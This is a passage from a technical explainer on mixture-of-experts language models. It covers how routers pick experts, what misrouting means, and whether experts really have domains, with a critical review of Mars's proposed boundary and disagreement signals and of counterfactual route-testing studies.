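# Detecting misrouting in mixture-of-experts models: boundary signals and disagreement among experts

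## How a mixture-of-experts model routes, and what counts as misrouting

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given piece of input. A small learned component, the router, picks which ones run. This saves computation because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters at any moment. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a typical case, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba that has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit). Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS also use this design.

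The router can choose a poor expert for an input, and two signs might reveal this while the model runs. The input may lie near or beyond the edge of what the chosen expert handles well, or several experts may produce conflicting outputs for it. Judging either sign requires knowing what a router computes and what makes a choice bad.

### One layer, step by step

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. For each token, the model passes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from block to block. Inside each block, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with *N* parallel ones.

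Let $x$ be the hidden state of one token as it enters the layer. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, slightly simplified, the router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W$ and adds a learned bias $b$, which yields one score per expert:

$$s = Wx + b$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. This set is the token's route:

$$S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k)$$

A softmax turns the selected scores into positive weights that sum to one:

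$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

Each selected expert $E_i$ transforms $x$, and the layer returns the weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Unselected experts do not run. The model then adds $h$ to the vector passed from block to block, which researchers call the residual stream because each block adds to it instead of replacing it. A dense model, which has one feed-forward network per block, adds that network's output to the stream in the same way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirms on two of IBM's Granite models that the expert mixture enters the stream this way.

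Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with $k = 2$ and router scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The layer selects A and B. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If A returns the vector (1, 0) and B returns (0, 2), the weighted sum is (0.73, 0.54). Adding this to a residual stream of (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.23, 1.04). Expert C contributes nothing, although it scored only 0.1 below B. This gap between the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring unselected one is the router margin.

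Implementations differ in how they compute the weights. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes the reverse order, with a softmax over all the scores first and the selection afterwards. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which documents a training library, also lists a sigmoid, a function that squashes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1; DeepSeek-V3 uses it. Every variant selects A and B in the example, but the weights come out differently:

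| Expert | Score | Softmax over A and B | Softmax over all four | Sigmoid, normalised over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.9 | none | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| D | −1.0 | none | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A monitor that took the largest weight as the router's confidence would report 73%, 57% or 34% for the same set of scores. Comparisons of confidence figures from two models therefore mean little without knowing how each model computes them.

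Routing happens separately for each token in each layer. Each layer has its own router with its own matrix, as the formulas in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) show. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each, so a 500-token answer involves 24,000 routing decisions, each with about 1.4 trillion possible outcomes. The model never picks one expert for the whole question. The router's input $x$ reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself, because attention has already combined them.

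### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choice. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, selects 6 of 64 experts per layer for each token and also runs 2 shared experts. The shared experts are meant to hold what is useful for nearly every token, such as basic grammar, so that the other experts do not each have to learn it. They may also reduce the effect of a bad routing decision, because part of the layer's output does not depend on it.

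Load balancing is meant to keep a few experts from taking most of the tokens during training. An expert that improves early attracts more tokens, which improve it further, until a handful of experts process most of the tokens and the rest stay useless. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* notes that uneven use harms both the model's quality and the efficiency of training. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective, commonly $N \sum_i f_i P_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. The penalty equals 1 when the load is even and rises to $N$ when one expert takes everything.

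DeepSeek's researchers avoid the penalty by raising an underused expert's score during selection, but they leave this adjustment out of the weights that combine the experts' outputs. An expert can then be selected over one with a higher raw score, so anyone measuring router margins in such a model has to use the adjusted scores. Both methods balance load using totals over many tokens. Yoon and colleagues stress that these totals don't show whether a particular token would have done better with different experts.

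### Three meanings of "misrouting"

In the everyday sense, misrouting means sending a token to an expert in the wrong subject, such as a legal term to a chemistry expert. Testing for this requires assigning a domain to each expert and each token, and either step can fail. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses languages written in different scripts to keep its domains as distinct as possible, but digits, punctuation and names still belong to no single domain. The testbed therefore runs a classifier over the tokens and defines a correct route only for those classified correctly and with high confidence, leaving the router free on the rest. *What Gets Activated* (2026) offers support for the everyday picture, identifying experts that respond to specialised vocabulary such as "treaty" and "hypertension".

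Another test is whether a different route would have predicted the next token better with the same amount of compute. Let $C(S)$ be the model's loss when route $S$ runs, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. The router chose badly if some other set $S'$ of $k$ experts has $C(S') < C(S)$. The test needs no domain labels, but it needs a continuation known to be good, which is why Yoon and colleagues apply it to solutions already verified as correct. It also needs a threshold, because with a trillion possible routes, at least one will nearly always do slightly better than the router's choice. It would be odd to call a gap of 0.2 percentage points a failure when the same researchers find average gaps of 20 points on hard tokens.

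The word can also refer to instability, in which a rounding error, a paraphrase or a little added noise changes the route. In the four-expert example, a disturbance that raises C's score by 0.2 puts C in B's place. At the switch, B and C have equal scores, so each would get a weight of about 0.27, and the layer's output jumps by $0.27 \times (E_C(x) - E_B(x))$ however small the disturbance was. The jump is harmless if the two experts compute nearly the same thing for this token. A changed route is evidence of fragility, but it is evidence of misrouting only if someone shows that one of the two routes served the token worse.

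The tests can disagree about the same token. Experts in the right subject may predict worse than a combination that nobody would have labelled as relevant. A router can also be entirely stable but wrong, choosing an unsuitable expert by a wide margin. This last case is the main concern of the proposal examined here.

### Mars's proposal

Forest Mars sets out that proposal in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026). He begins with human experts, who can do worse than novices, despite sound training, on a problem that resembles their own field but works differently underneath. His main example is the physicists and mathematicians who applied their models to derivatives pricing before the 2008 crash. Mars calls this transitive expert error. He attributes it to experts putting too much weight on surface features, such as shared vocabulary, and remaining just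 as confident when they leave their own field.

Mars then applies this account to routers. Someone asks, "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?", meaning a fishing net. Because "net", "load" and "handle" often appear together in computing text, the router sends the input to a computer-science expert, which produces a fluent answer about network throughput. The usual checks don't flag the answer, because the prose is coherent and each word is probable given the one before. Mars regards such outputs, which are confident and plausible but wrong about causes, as a distinct type of hallucination that clusters at the borders between domains.

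He distinguishes routing-induced failures, in which a suitable expert exists but the router selects another, from coverage-induced failures, in which no suitable expert exists but the router must still select an expert. His example of a coverage-induced failure is a question about network effects in economics, such as how a marketplace gains value as users join. A networking expert would apply bandwidth and protocol design, and a graph-theory expert would apply measures of centrality, but neither would help explain how buyers and sellers respond to one another.

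The layer equations partly support Mars's point about forced choice. Subtracting 5 from every score in the four-expert example still leaves A and B selected, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. The support is only partial because a selected expert can return a vector close to zero, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. The same arithmetic weakens one of Mars's diagnostic signs, that scores will be low across all experts when none of them fits. Because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the output, training on prediction alone gives the overall level of the scores no fixed meaning, and a low top score need not indicate a poor fit. The sign is more likely to work with sigmoid weights, which do depend on that level.

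Mars proposes six measures:

- Run several experts with comparable router scores and treat divergent outputs as a sign that the input lies at a boundary.
- Train each expert on inputs that share its vocabulary but need different reasoning, so that it learns to express uncertainty on them.
- Add a "meta-expert", a small classifier that judges whether an input falls within the competence of the system as a whole.
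- Detect gaps in coverage by combining an input's distance from every expert's training data with disagreement among the experts.
- Keep training stable, because experts that form badly will have no clear boundaries to detect.
- Train the router and the experts on contrasting pairs, such as neural networks in biology and in machine learning, and on synthetic boundary cases.

*Harder Tasks Need More Experts* (2024) is a precedent for the proposal to run extra experts. Its method activates more experts when the router's confidence in its selection is low, and it beats fixed top-k routing on several benchmarks. The method treats low confidence as a sign of difficulty, whereas Mars's aim is to detect whether the input is foreign.

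Mars reports no experiments to test any of this. He says an experimental set-up is forthcoming and calls his failure cases "theoretical illustrations" that still need validation in deployed systems. He does make falsifiable predictions: disagreement among experts should track what human specialists identify as boundary cases, an expert's output should grow more uncertain as inputs move away from its training domain, and a meta-expert should clearly outperform a simple confidence threshold. He nevertheless concludes that disagreement flags coverage gaps reliably enough to trigger abstention, without measuring that reliability.

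Two of Mars's claims also together imply that his disagreement signal does not apply to the failure that motivates it. He describes the typical routing-induced failure as one expert activated with high confidence, and he holds that disagreement is meaningful only among experts with comparable router scores and is noise when the scores are very unequal. He concedes something similar when he explains that ensembles (groups of models that vote) fail to catch these errors because experts misled by the same words will give the same wrong answer. The signal might still work on inputs where the router gives two specialists similar scores, but those are not the confident mistakes he describes.

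His premise that surface vocabulary drives the router is also open to doubt. He cites a 2023 work attributed to Allingham and titled "Sparse MoEs meet Out-of-Distribution Detection". A paper with the same first author and a similar title, *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021), studies image classifiers, so it has no bearing on shared words. On language models, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) finds that two sentences share fewer experts when a word has different senses in them, and *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) finds that routes differ between problems even at the step where the model emits the same token. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that word identity still accounts for part of what different domains share inside experts. These results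 rule out a router that relies only on the identity of a word such as "net", but a router that is sensitive to context can still choose wrongly.

The fishing-net sentence doesn't mention fish, so a human who read it on its own might well think of computers too. A fair test would put the sentence once after a passage about trawlers and once after a passage about servers, then compare the routes and the answers.

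### Routing inside a model and routing between models

Mars also applies his framework to systems that send a query to one of several complete language models, agents that select tools, and systems that choose which document collection to search. These only loosely resemble mixture-of-experts layers, and the differences affect what one can measure.

A router between whole models typically decides once per query. The chosen model, here a whole-model expert, processes the full text and returns an answer, along with probabilities for its words if the operator has access to them. The operator can also send the query to a second model and compare the two readable answers. The fishing-net story fits this arrangement well, because the router responds to computing vocabulary and sends the question to a model tuned for code, which returns an answer about servers. Inside a single model, no one decision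 sends the whole question to the wrong expert. The misreading would have to build up over many tokens and layers, and later layers could correct it.

An expert inside a layer returns a vector, which the layer blends with those of other experts and adds to the residual stream. Only the end of the model turns the stream into probabilities. Mars's request that experts produce flatter probability distributions near a boundary therefore applies directly to experts that are whole models, but has to be adapted for feed-forward experts. Allingham and colleagues tried one adaptation in image models. In the last expert layer, they kept the selected experts' outputs separate instead of summing them, so that each led to its own prediction. With two experts, the predictions hardly differed. Their average divergence (a measure that is zero for identical distributions) was 0.032, against 0.217 in a design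 that gave each of two predictions its own group of experts. Language models may behave differently, but these results suggest that experts trained to have their outputs summed do not automatically give independent predictions. Success with disagreement between whole models therefore cannot be taken as evidence for disagreement between experts within one model.

### How to score a detector

Each of these warning signs gives a score for each token or query. AUROC is the most common measure of how well such a score separates bad routes from good ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad route scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half.

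Suppose a detector gives three misrouted tokens the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four well-routed tokens the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a misrouted token with a well-routed one. The token at 0.9 scores higher than all four well-routed tokens, and the tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three of them. The misrouted token therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of misrouted tokens caught against the share of well-routed tokens falsely flagged as the alarm threshold falls, and the area under it equals the share of pairs counted above.

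AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still give useless probabilities. In practice, better ranking doesn't always come with better probabilities. Allingham and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts image models beat dense ones at detecting unfamiliar images at every model size but one, while the dense models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare bad routes are, so if they are rare enough, most alarms will be false even when AUROC is high.

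The result also depends on which definition of misrouting was used for the labels. A small router margin should predict very well which routes will flip under noise, since a route flips when the noise exceeds the margin. The same margin could do no better than chance at predicting labels for mismatched subjects, and it could do worse if Mars is right about confident mistakes.

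## Whether experts have domains

Both warning signs rest on the premise that an expert has a domain, a range of inputs it handles well, and that an input can fall outside it. This premise dates back to the architecture's origin in 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, described how to train many separate networks so that each learns to handle a subset of the training cases. The networks compete for cases, so they learn different patterns and end up computing different functions, without anyone deciding in advance which cases belong together. When tested on telling vowels apart, the procedure divided the task among the networks.

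### What training leaves open

Early mixtures often ran every network on every input and used the router only to weight the outputs. Current models run only the selected experts, which divides the training much more strictly. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, write out the loss for a layer that selects a single expert. For an input $x$ with label $y$, which is either 1 or −1, the loss is

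$$\ell\big(y \, \pi_m(x) \, f_m(x)\big), \qquad m = \arg\max_j \,\big(h_j(x) + r_j\big)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the router score of expert $j$, $r_j$ is random noise between 0 and 1 that is added to the score during training, $f_m(x)$ is the chosen expert's output and $\pi_m(x)$ is its softmax weight. The function $\ell$ is small when the output has the right sign and a large magnitude. The formula contains only the internal weights of expert $m$, so every other expert has a gradient of zero on this input and learns nothing from it. The same is true of the unselected experts in layers that select several. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 120 of the 128 experts in a layer learn nothing from a given token.

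Training therefore does nothing to make an expert's output correct, small or uncertain on tokens that the router sent elsewhere. Because of the noise, however, an expert whose score is less than one point below the highest will sometimes receive the token anyway, so its training extends slightly beyond the region where it normally scores highest.

Chen and colleagues prove that experts can specialise in this way for artificial data whose examples fall into clusters. One part of each example marks its cluster, another carries the label in a form specific to that cluster, and a third is misleading because it carries another cluster's label signal with a random sign. When the misleading signal is as strong as the true one, any single expert of the type they study gets at least an eighth of the examples wrong. A mixture of such experts reaches nearly 100% accuracy. Each expert specialises in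 at least one cluster, the router learns the cluster markers, and the random starting weights determine which expert gets which cluster.

A simple version of Mars's transitive expert error occurs in this artificial setting, although Chen and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. An expert that has learned to read cluster 2's label signal may receive an example from cluster 1 that carries the same signal as its misleading part. The expert will respond about as strongly as it does on its own cluster, but it will be right only half the time, because the signal's sign is random. On examples from cluster 1 without that signal, it will respond weakly. The strength of its output is therefore a poor guide in the case Mars worries about, where a foreign input contains something familiar. However, the proof assumes that the data fall into clean clusters, and only measurement can show whether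 text does.

### What experts in language models respond to

The simplest measurement counts which experts process text from different subjects. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) compared expert use in the middle layers of five models on 100 sequences of general web text and 100 of mathematical text. Sequences with similar hidden states used similar experts, and pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same one, so subjects do separate at this coarse level. However, other studies that Wang and colleagues review find that a small core of experts takes most of the traffic in every subject, and that only the peripheral experts are sensitive to the domain.

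Evidence from inside experts also only partly supports the idea that they have domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* identifies neurons, the individual units within an expert, that matter for exactly one domain. On average, 13% to 23% of experts hold 66% to 83% of a domain's exclusive neurons. Despite this strong concentration, the same expert can contain exclusive neurons for several domains, and the paper calls such experts "mixed".

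Some experts have no subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many rarely active features, to label the 128 experts of one layer and sort them into eleven domains. Eight of these are subject areas. The other three cover text form, language, and names and identifiers, and contain 36 experts, or 28.1% of the layer. Of these, 21 belong to text form and deal with things like punctuation, delimiters and garbled characters. The grouping seems to capture something real, since 19 of the 20 pairs of experts that overlap most share a domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. But an expert on punctuation has no subject that an input could fall outside, in the way that a question about fishing falls outside computing.

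Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts usually specialise in narrow tasks. They labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they found the passages in which it changed the residual stream most, measured as its router weight times the length of its output vector. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description from the top 20 passages, and a second pass tested the description on fresh examples. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false matches and has a maximum of 1. One expert in OLMoE, an open model, closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. Another deals with patents and legal citations, which is closer to a domain in the everyday sense.

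The labels describe where an expert matters most, not where its competence ends. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has a label about the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. But each expert in that model processes on average one in sixteen (8/128) of the tokens that pass through its layer, and Iranian administration cannot account for a sixteenth of ordinary text. Unless the router almost never selects this expert, which load balancing discourages, the expert must also process many tokens that the label doesn't cover. Someone building a boundary detector would need to know about those tokens too.

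Herbst and colleagues also tried a measurement without written labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters, using from 10 to 5,000 of them, and calculated how far the tokens each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Finer clusters nearly always raise this score, since splitting a cluster cannot hide a difference, but an expert that covered a whole subject evenly would score about the same at both settings. The size of the gap is therefore evidence against broad subject experts. The measurement cannot help answer the fishing-net question, because it puts each vocabulary item in only one cluster and so treats "net" the same in a passage about trawlers as in one about servers.

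### Routing follows the arrangement of hidden states

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for these untidy results. Since the router is a linear map, the scores of two tokens with hidden states $x$ and $x'$ differ by $W(x - x')$, and

$$\|Wx - Wx'\| \le \|W\| \, \|x - x'\|$$

Similar hidden states must therefore receive similar scores. Their own bound is tighter because it counts only the directions along which hidden states actually vary. Hidden states that are far apart can also receive identical scores, if they differ only in directions that $W$ ignores. On this account, specialisation in routing comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and that arrangement need not follow human subject categories.

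Load balancing affects which differences the router responds to. A component shared by all hidden states would push every token towards the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the balancing penalty, that if a router nearly minimises the penalty, the shared component must add the same amount to every expert's score and so cannot affect which experts are chosen. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Models trained without the penalty did not show the same pattern.

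Their evidence that routing doesn't follow human categories is uneven. They took solutions that 60 models wrote for 30 competition math problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same writer. The way a solution is written evidently affects routing about as much as the problem does. But all 30 problems were mathematical, so the result is only weak evidence against the existence of experts for mathematics as a whole.

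A test on unrelated texts is harder to reconcile with the idea that experts have subject domains. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model processed them as input. Their routes separated only as the model generated its answer to the question. Wang and colleagues then kept 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's completions. They suspect that the fixed opening of gpt-oss's answers causes this pattern. ERNIE-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, showed no comparable collapse in routing. For gpt-oss, at least, a monitor that inspected only the prompt's routes in those layers would place the Wimbledon passage and the exam question in the same domain.

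### The same word in different senses

Mars's example depends on how the model routes "net" and "load", so the most relevant experiments put one word in two contexts and compare the routes. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) found that different senses of a word share fewer experts. They used about 1,000 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes not. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in its context and counted the experts that the two sentences shared in each layer.

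Raw counts would be misleading, because two random selections of $k$ experts from $N$ share $k^2/N$ on average. That is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256, and 0.5 for Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8. Olson and colleagues therefore rescaled the counts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

Four shared experts in DeepSeek-R1 give a score of 0.48, and one shared expert in a Mixtral model gives 0.33. Pairs with different senses scored lower in all three models, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, and 11.1 and 7.8 for the Mixtral models). It was largest in the middle layers and grew with model size.

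There are two reasons for caution. The prompt asked for a definition, so identifying the word's sense was the task, whereas in ordinary text the sense of a passing word may affect routing less. Sentences that use a word in different senses also tend to differ in topic, so a router that responded only to topic would produce much the same result.

Smaller demonstrations point the same way. Wang and colleagues put "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context, and found that gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts in its first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report that "bank" takes 86% different experts after "muddy river" and after "the central". This difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because their small experimental model selects only four experts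 at a time. If the two contexts share one expert, they use seven distinct experts in total, and the overlap is 1/7, or 14%. They tested a single word and did not report the overlap between two contexts in which "bank" means a riverbank.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, show how a router can be insensitive to the word itself. They split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that does not:

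$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

A router with 128 experts can respond to at most 128 directions in a hidden state that typically has thousands. In six models, Ye and colleagues found that token identity lies mainly in the directions the router can't respond to, especially in the middle layers. The selected expert still receives the whole hidden state, so token identity can influence what an expert computes even where it hardly influences which expert runs.

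Even a router that ignores the word itself could send Mars's fishing-net sentence to a computing expert. If earlier layers have already interpreted the sentence in the computing sense, the hidden state will resemble those of computing text, and by the inequality above the router will score it similarly. The mistake then occurred before the router, and the selected expert suits the hidden state it receives. The router's scores and the expert's output could both look normal. None of the word-sense tests would catch this, because they compare routes without measuring whether either route led to a better answer.

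### Single experts, paths and groups

A sequence of experts may be specific even if each expert serves many purposes. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, over about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that followed exactly the same path. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, marked a data type in Python code or separated hours from minutes.

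Some of this precision is automatic, since requiring a match in nine layers produces narrower groups than requiring a match in one. To check whether this explained all of it, Ye and colleagues clustered the visible and blind parts of the hidden state separately in each layer, then grouped the tokens that fell into the same clusters throughout. Ten tokens sampled from a group based on the blind part included only 1.1 distinct tokens on average. For groups based on the visible part, the average was 4.3, and the distinct tokens shared a function. So the paths group tokens by something other than their form, although they record only the top expert and not the others that run alongside it.

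*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) tested whether these paths affect what the model does. They built a path from the experts that a set of related words uses most often, then forced other tokens onto it by adding a constant to the target expert's router score in each layer. When they moved a colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B from the data-type path to the clock-time path, the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. Moving the colon to a random path instead lowered the share to 2%.

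Subjects were much harder to control. A path built from Chinese words for religion raised the probability of English religious words about sevenfold, which is good evidence that the path carries meaning across languages. But the probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly and law weakly. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably, and the path for nature raised the probability of religious words while lowering that of words about nature. Medicine should have been an easy case if paths generally corresponded to subjects.

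The intervention was also unnaturally strong, giving the target expert about 96% of the total weight, whereas a top expert normally gets about 42%. With the weight set to 42%, the religion effect shrank to 3.45 times the model's normal level, and at an equal share of one eighth it disappeared. The results also varied by model. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion path raised religious words less than a random path did.

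Removing an expert tests whether the model needs it. Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert at a time from tokens the router had sent to it, and found no reliable loss beyond that from removing a comparable expert. The model may compensate for a single missing expert. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, by contrast, blocking one expert lowered the probability of time-related words by 34%, and blocking another lowered the probability of place names by 23%. However, each of their experts is a single neuron in a model with fewer than 100 million parameters. They also compared these drops with the effect of blocking a random expert, which is a weak baseline because any one of the 1,024 experts is seldom in use and blocking it usually changes nothing.

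Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for the experts that models use to recall specific facts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. Given the words "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", a model should score "Virginia" above a wrong answer such as "Milan". Lu and colleagues weakened this preference by adding noise to the name of the road, then restored parts of the computation from the run without noise to see how much of the preference returned. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and tested both on 128 others. The figures below are differences in the model's raw output scores.

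| What they restored or compared | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, layer 44 | Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of all selected experts | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Chosen expert alone | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert minus other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 alone accounts for about half of what the layer restores. In Mixtral, the chosen expert does worse than the other active one, but the pair the router selected beats randomly chosen pairs by 0.30, so the effect there comes from the pair together. Wang and colleagues describe Mixtral's experts as showing little specialisation, probably because its training started from an existing dense model, and that might explain the difference. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open because they have only two models, which differ in many other ways.

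The domain of expert 69 in Qwen3 looks more like an operation, completing factual statements, than a subject such as roads. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active for at least half of the first 128 facts, so they selected for breadth. Inserting the expert's contribution from a different fact restored nothing, which means that its output differs from fact to fact. Restoring the expert's own contribution never brought the correct answer back to first place, so it plays only a partial role in completing the statement.

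### A working definition

The evidence supports a definition of a domain that contains no subject label. For expert $i$ in a given layer, let

$$D_i = \{\,x : i \in \mathrm{TopK}(Wx + b,\, k)\,\}$$

be the region of hidden states for which the router selects it. The expert's domain is the part of $D_i$ that training data filled. One can then describe the domain by saying, for instance, that it contains five times as many legal tokens as the layer's average, but the description is a summary and has no sharp edge of its own. Nor does the definition guarantee competence. Training reduces average loss over the domain and can leave particular inputs in it badly served.

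The phrase "outside the expert's domain" can refer to two edges, which the definition separates. The first is the routing boundary, the border of $D_i$, where the router stops selecting the expert. Any input the expert processes is by definition inside it. The second lies within $D_i$, where the training data thin out. The router can score an expert well above the others even on an input far beyond this second edge, as it would in Mars's confident mistakes. An input close to the routing boundary can also be entirely familiar to the experts on both sides. A detector for one edge may therefore fail completely on the other.

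Taking the path as the unit gives domains that are narrower and easier to interpret, but there are far too many paths to catalogue. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion sequences of top experts, and Ye and colleagues sampled about 10 million tokens. Most possible paths will be absent from any reference data, so a new path is not by itself a sign of misrouting. A detector would have to measure how closely a path resembles known ones, and it could do so only after the token had passed through those layers.

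If the unit is the group, as in Mixtral, the domain belongs to a set of experts. Training has shaped their weighted sum, so the individual outputs need not make sense alone. For example, two experts with equal weights might return (2, 0) and (0, 2) because the next layer needs (1, 1), and their outputs would differ because the experts divide the work. An extra expert run only for comparison was not part of that sum during training on similar tokens, so its output could differ from the others even when the router had chosen well.

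## Finding out whether a route was wrong

Scoring a detector requires examples where the quality of the route is already known. Subject labels are a poor source of these, since experts seldom correspond to subjects. The other option is to change the route and see whether the model does better. Yoon and colleagues did this one token at a time. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, worked with whole problems, each posed once as text and once as an image.

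### Trying other routes for the same token

Yoon and colleagues had each model solve competition problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset and kept one solution with a correct final answer per problem. At each token of a solution, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores in one layer, added random noise to those scores and selected the top $k$ again. They did this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes, each of which required as much compute as the original. They substituted each alternative at that one token and layer, recomputed the expert weights and ran the rest of the model as usual. They scored each route by the probability the model then gave to the next token in the solution.

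They sorted the tokens by the average score of the alternative routes. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78.7% of tokens were "confident", with an average above 90%. The route hardly matters for these tokens. The router's choice gave the next token a probability of 99.6%, and the best of the 33 routes gave it 99.8%. Another 14.3% were "ambiguous", and for these the router's choice gave 77.9% and the best route 88.9%. The last 6.9% were "fragile", with an average of 50% or less. On fragile tokens the router's choice gave 40.2% and the best route 60.6%, and the router chose the best route for only 0.8% of them.

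The other three models show a similar gap on fragile tokens. The last column shows the expected result of picking one of the 33 routes at random.

| Fragile tokens, last layer (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE-1B-7B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 6.9 | 12.8 | 11.9 | 14.8 | |
| Probability under standard route | 40.2 | 26.2 | 42.6 | 57.3 | |
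| Probability under best route | 60.6 | 38.1 | 67.5 | 78.1 | |
| Standard route is best | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Standard route in top 5 | 10.5 | 23.7 | 5.1 | 27.8 | 15.2 |
| Standard route in top 10 | 36.7 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 59.0 | 30.3 |

Within Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap on fragile tokens was 11.4 percentage points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. According to Yoon and colleagues, the gap increases because no later routing can make up for a poor choice in the last layer. The gap was also about 20 points on two other sets of competition problems and on graduate-level science questions.

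Large gaps occur only away from the confident tokens, partly because a token that already has a probability of 99.6% can gain at most 0.4 percentage points, however bad its route. Labels based on this gap will therefore mostly mark tokens where the model was unsure, and a detector that measured only the model's uncertainty could score well on them.

### How much of the gap is hindsight

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens and fails to select better routes that exist. Better routes do exist in the sense that rerunning the best one would give the same 60.6%. But they found that route by looking at the next token, which isn't available when a router has to select a route.

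Suppose a model has finished a step in a proof and could continue with "So" or "Therefore". The standard route gives each word a 50% probability. One alternative route gives "So" 70% and "Therefore" 30%, and another does the reverse. Whichever word the model writes, one of the alternatives gave it a probability 20 percentage points higher than the standard route did. The standard route still wasn't a mistake, because both words lead to the same answer.

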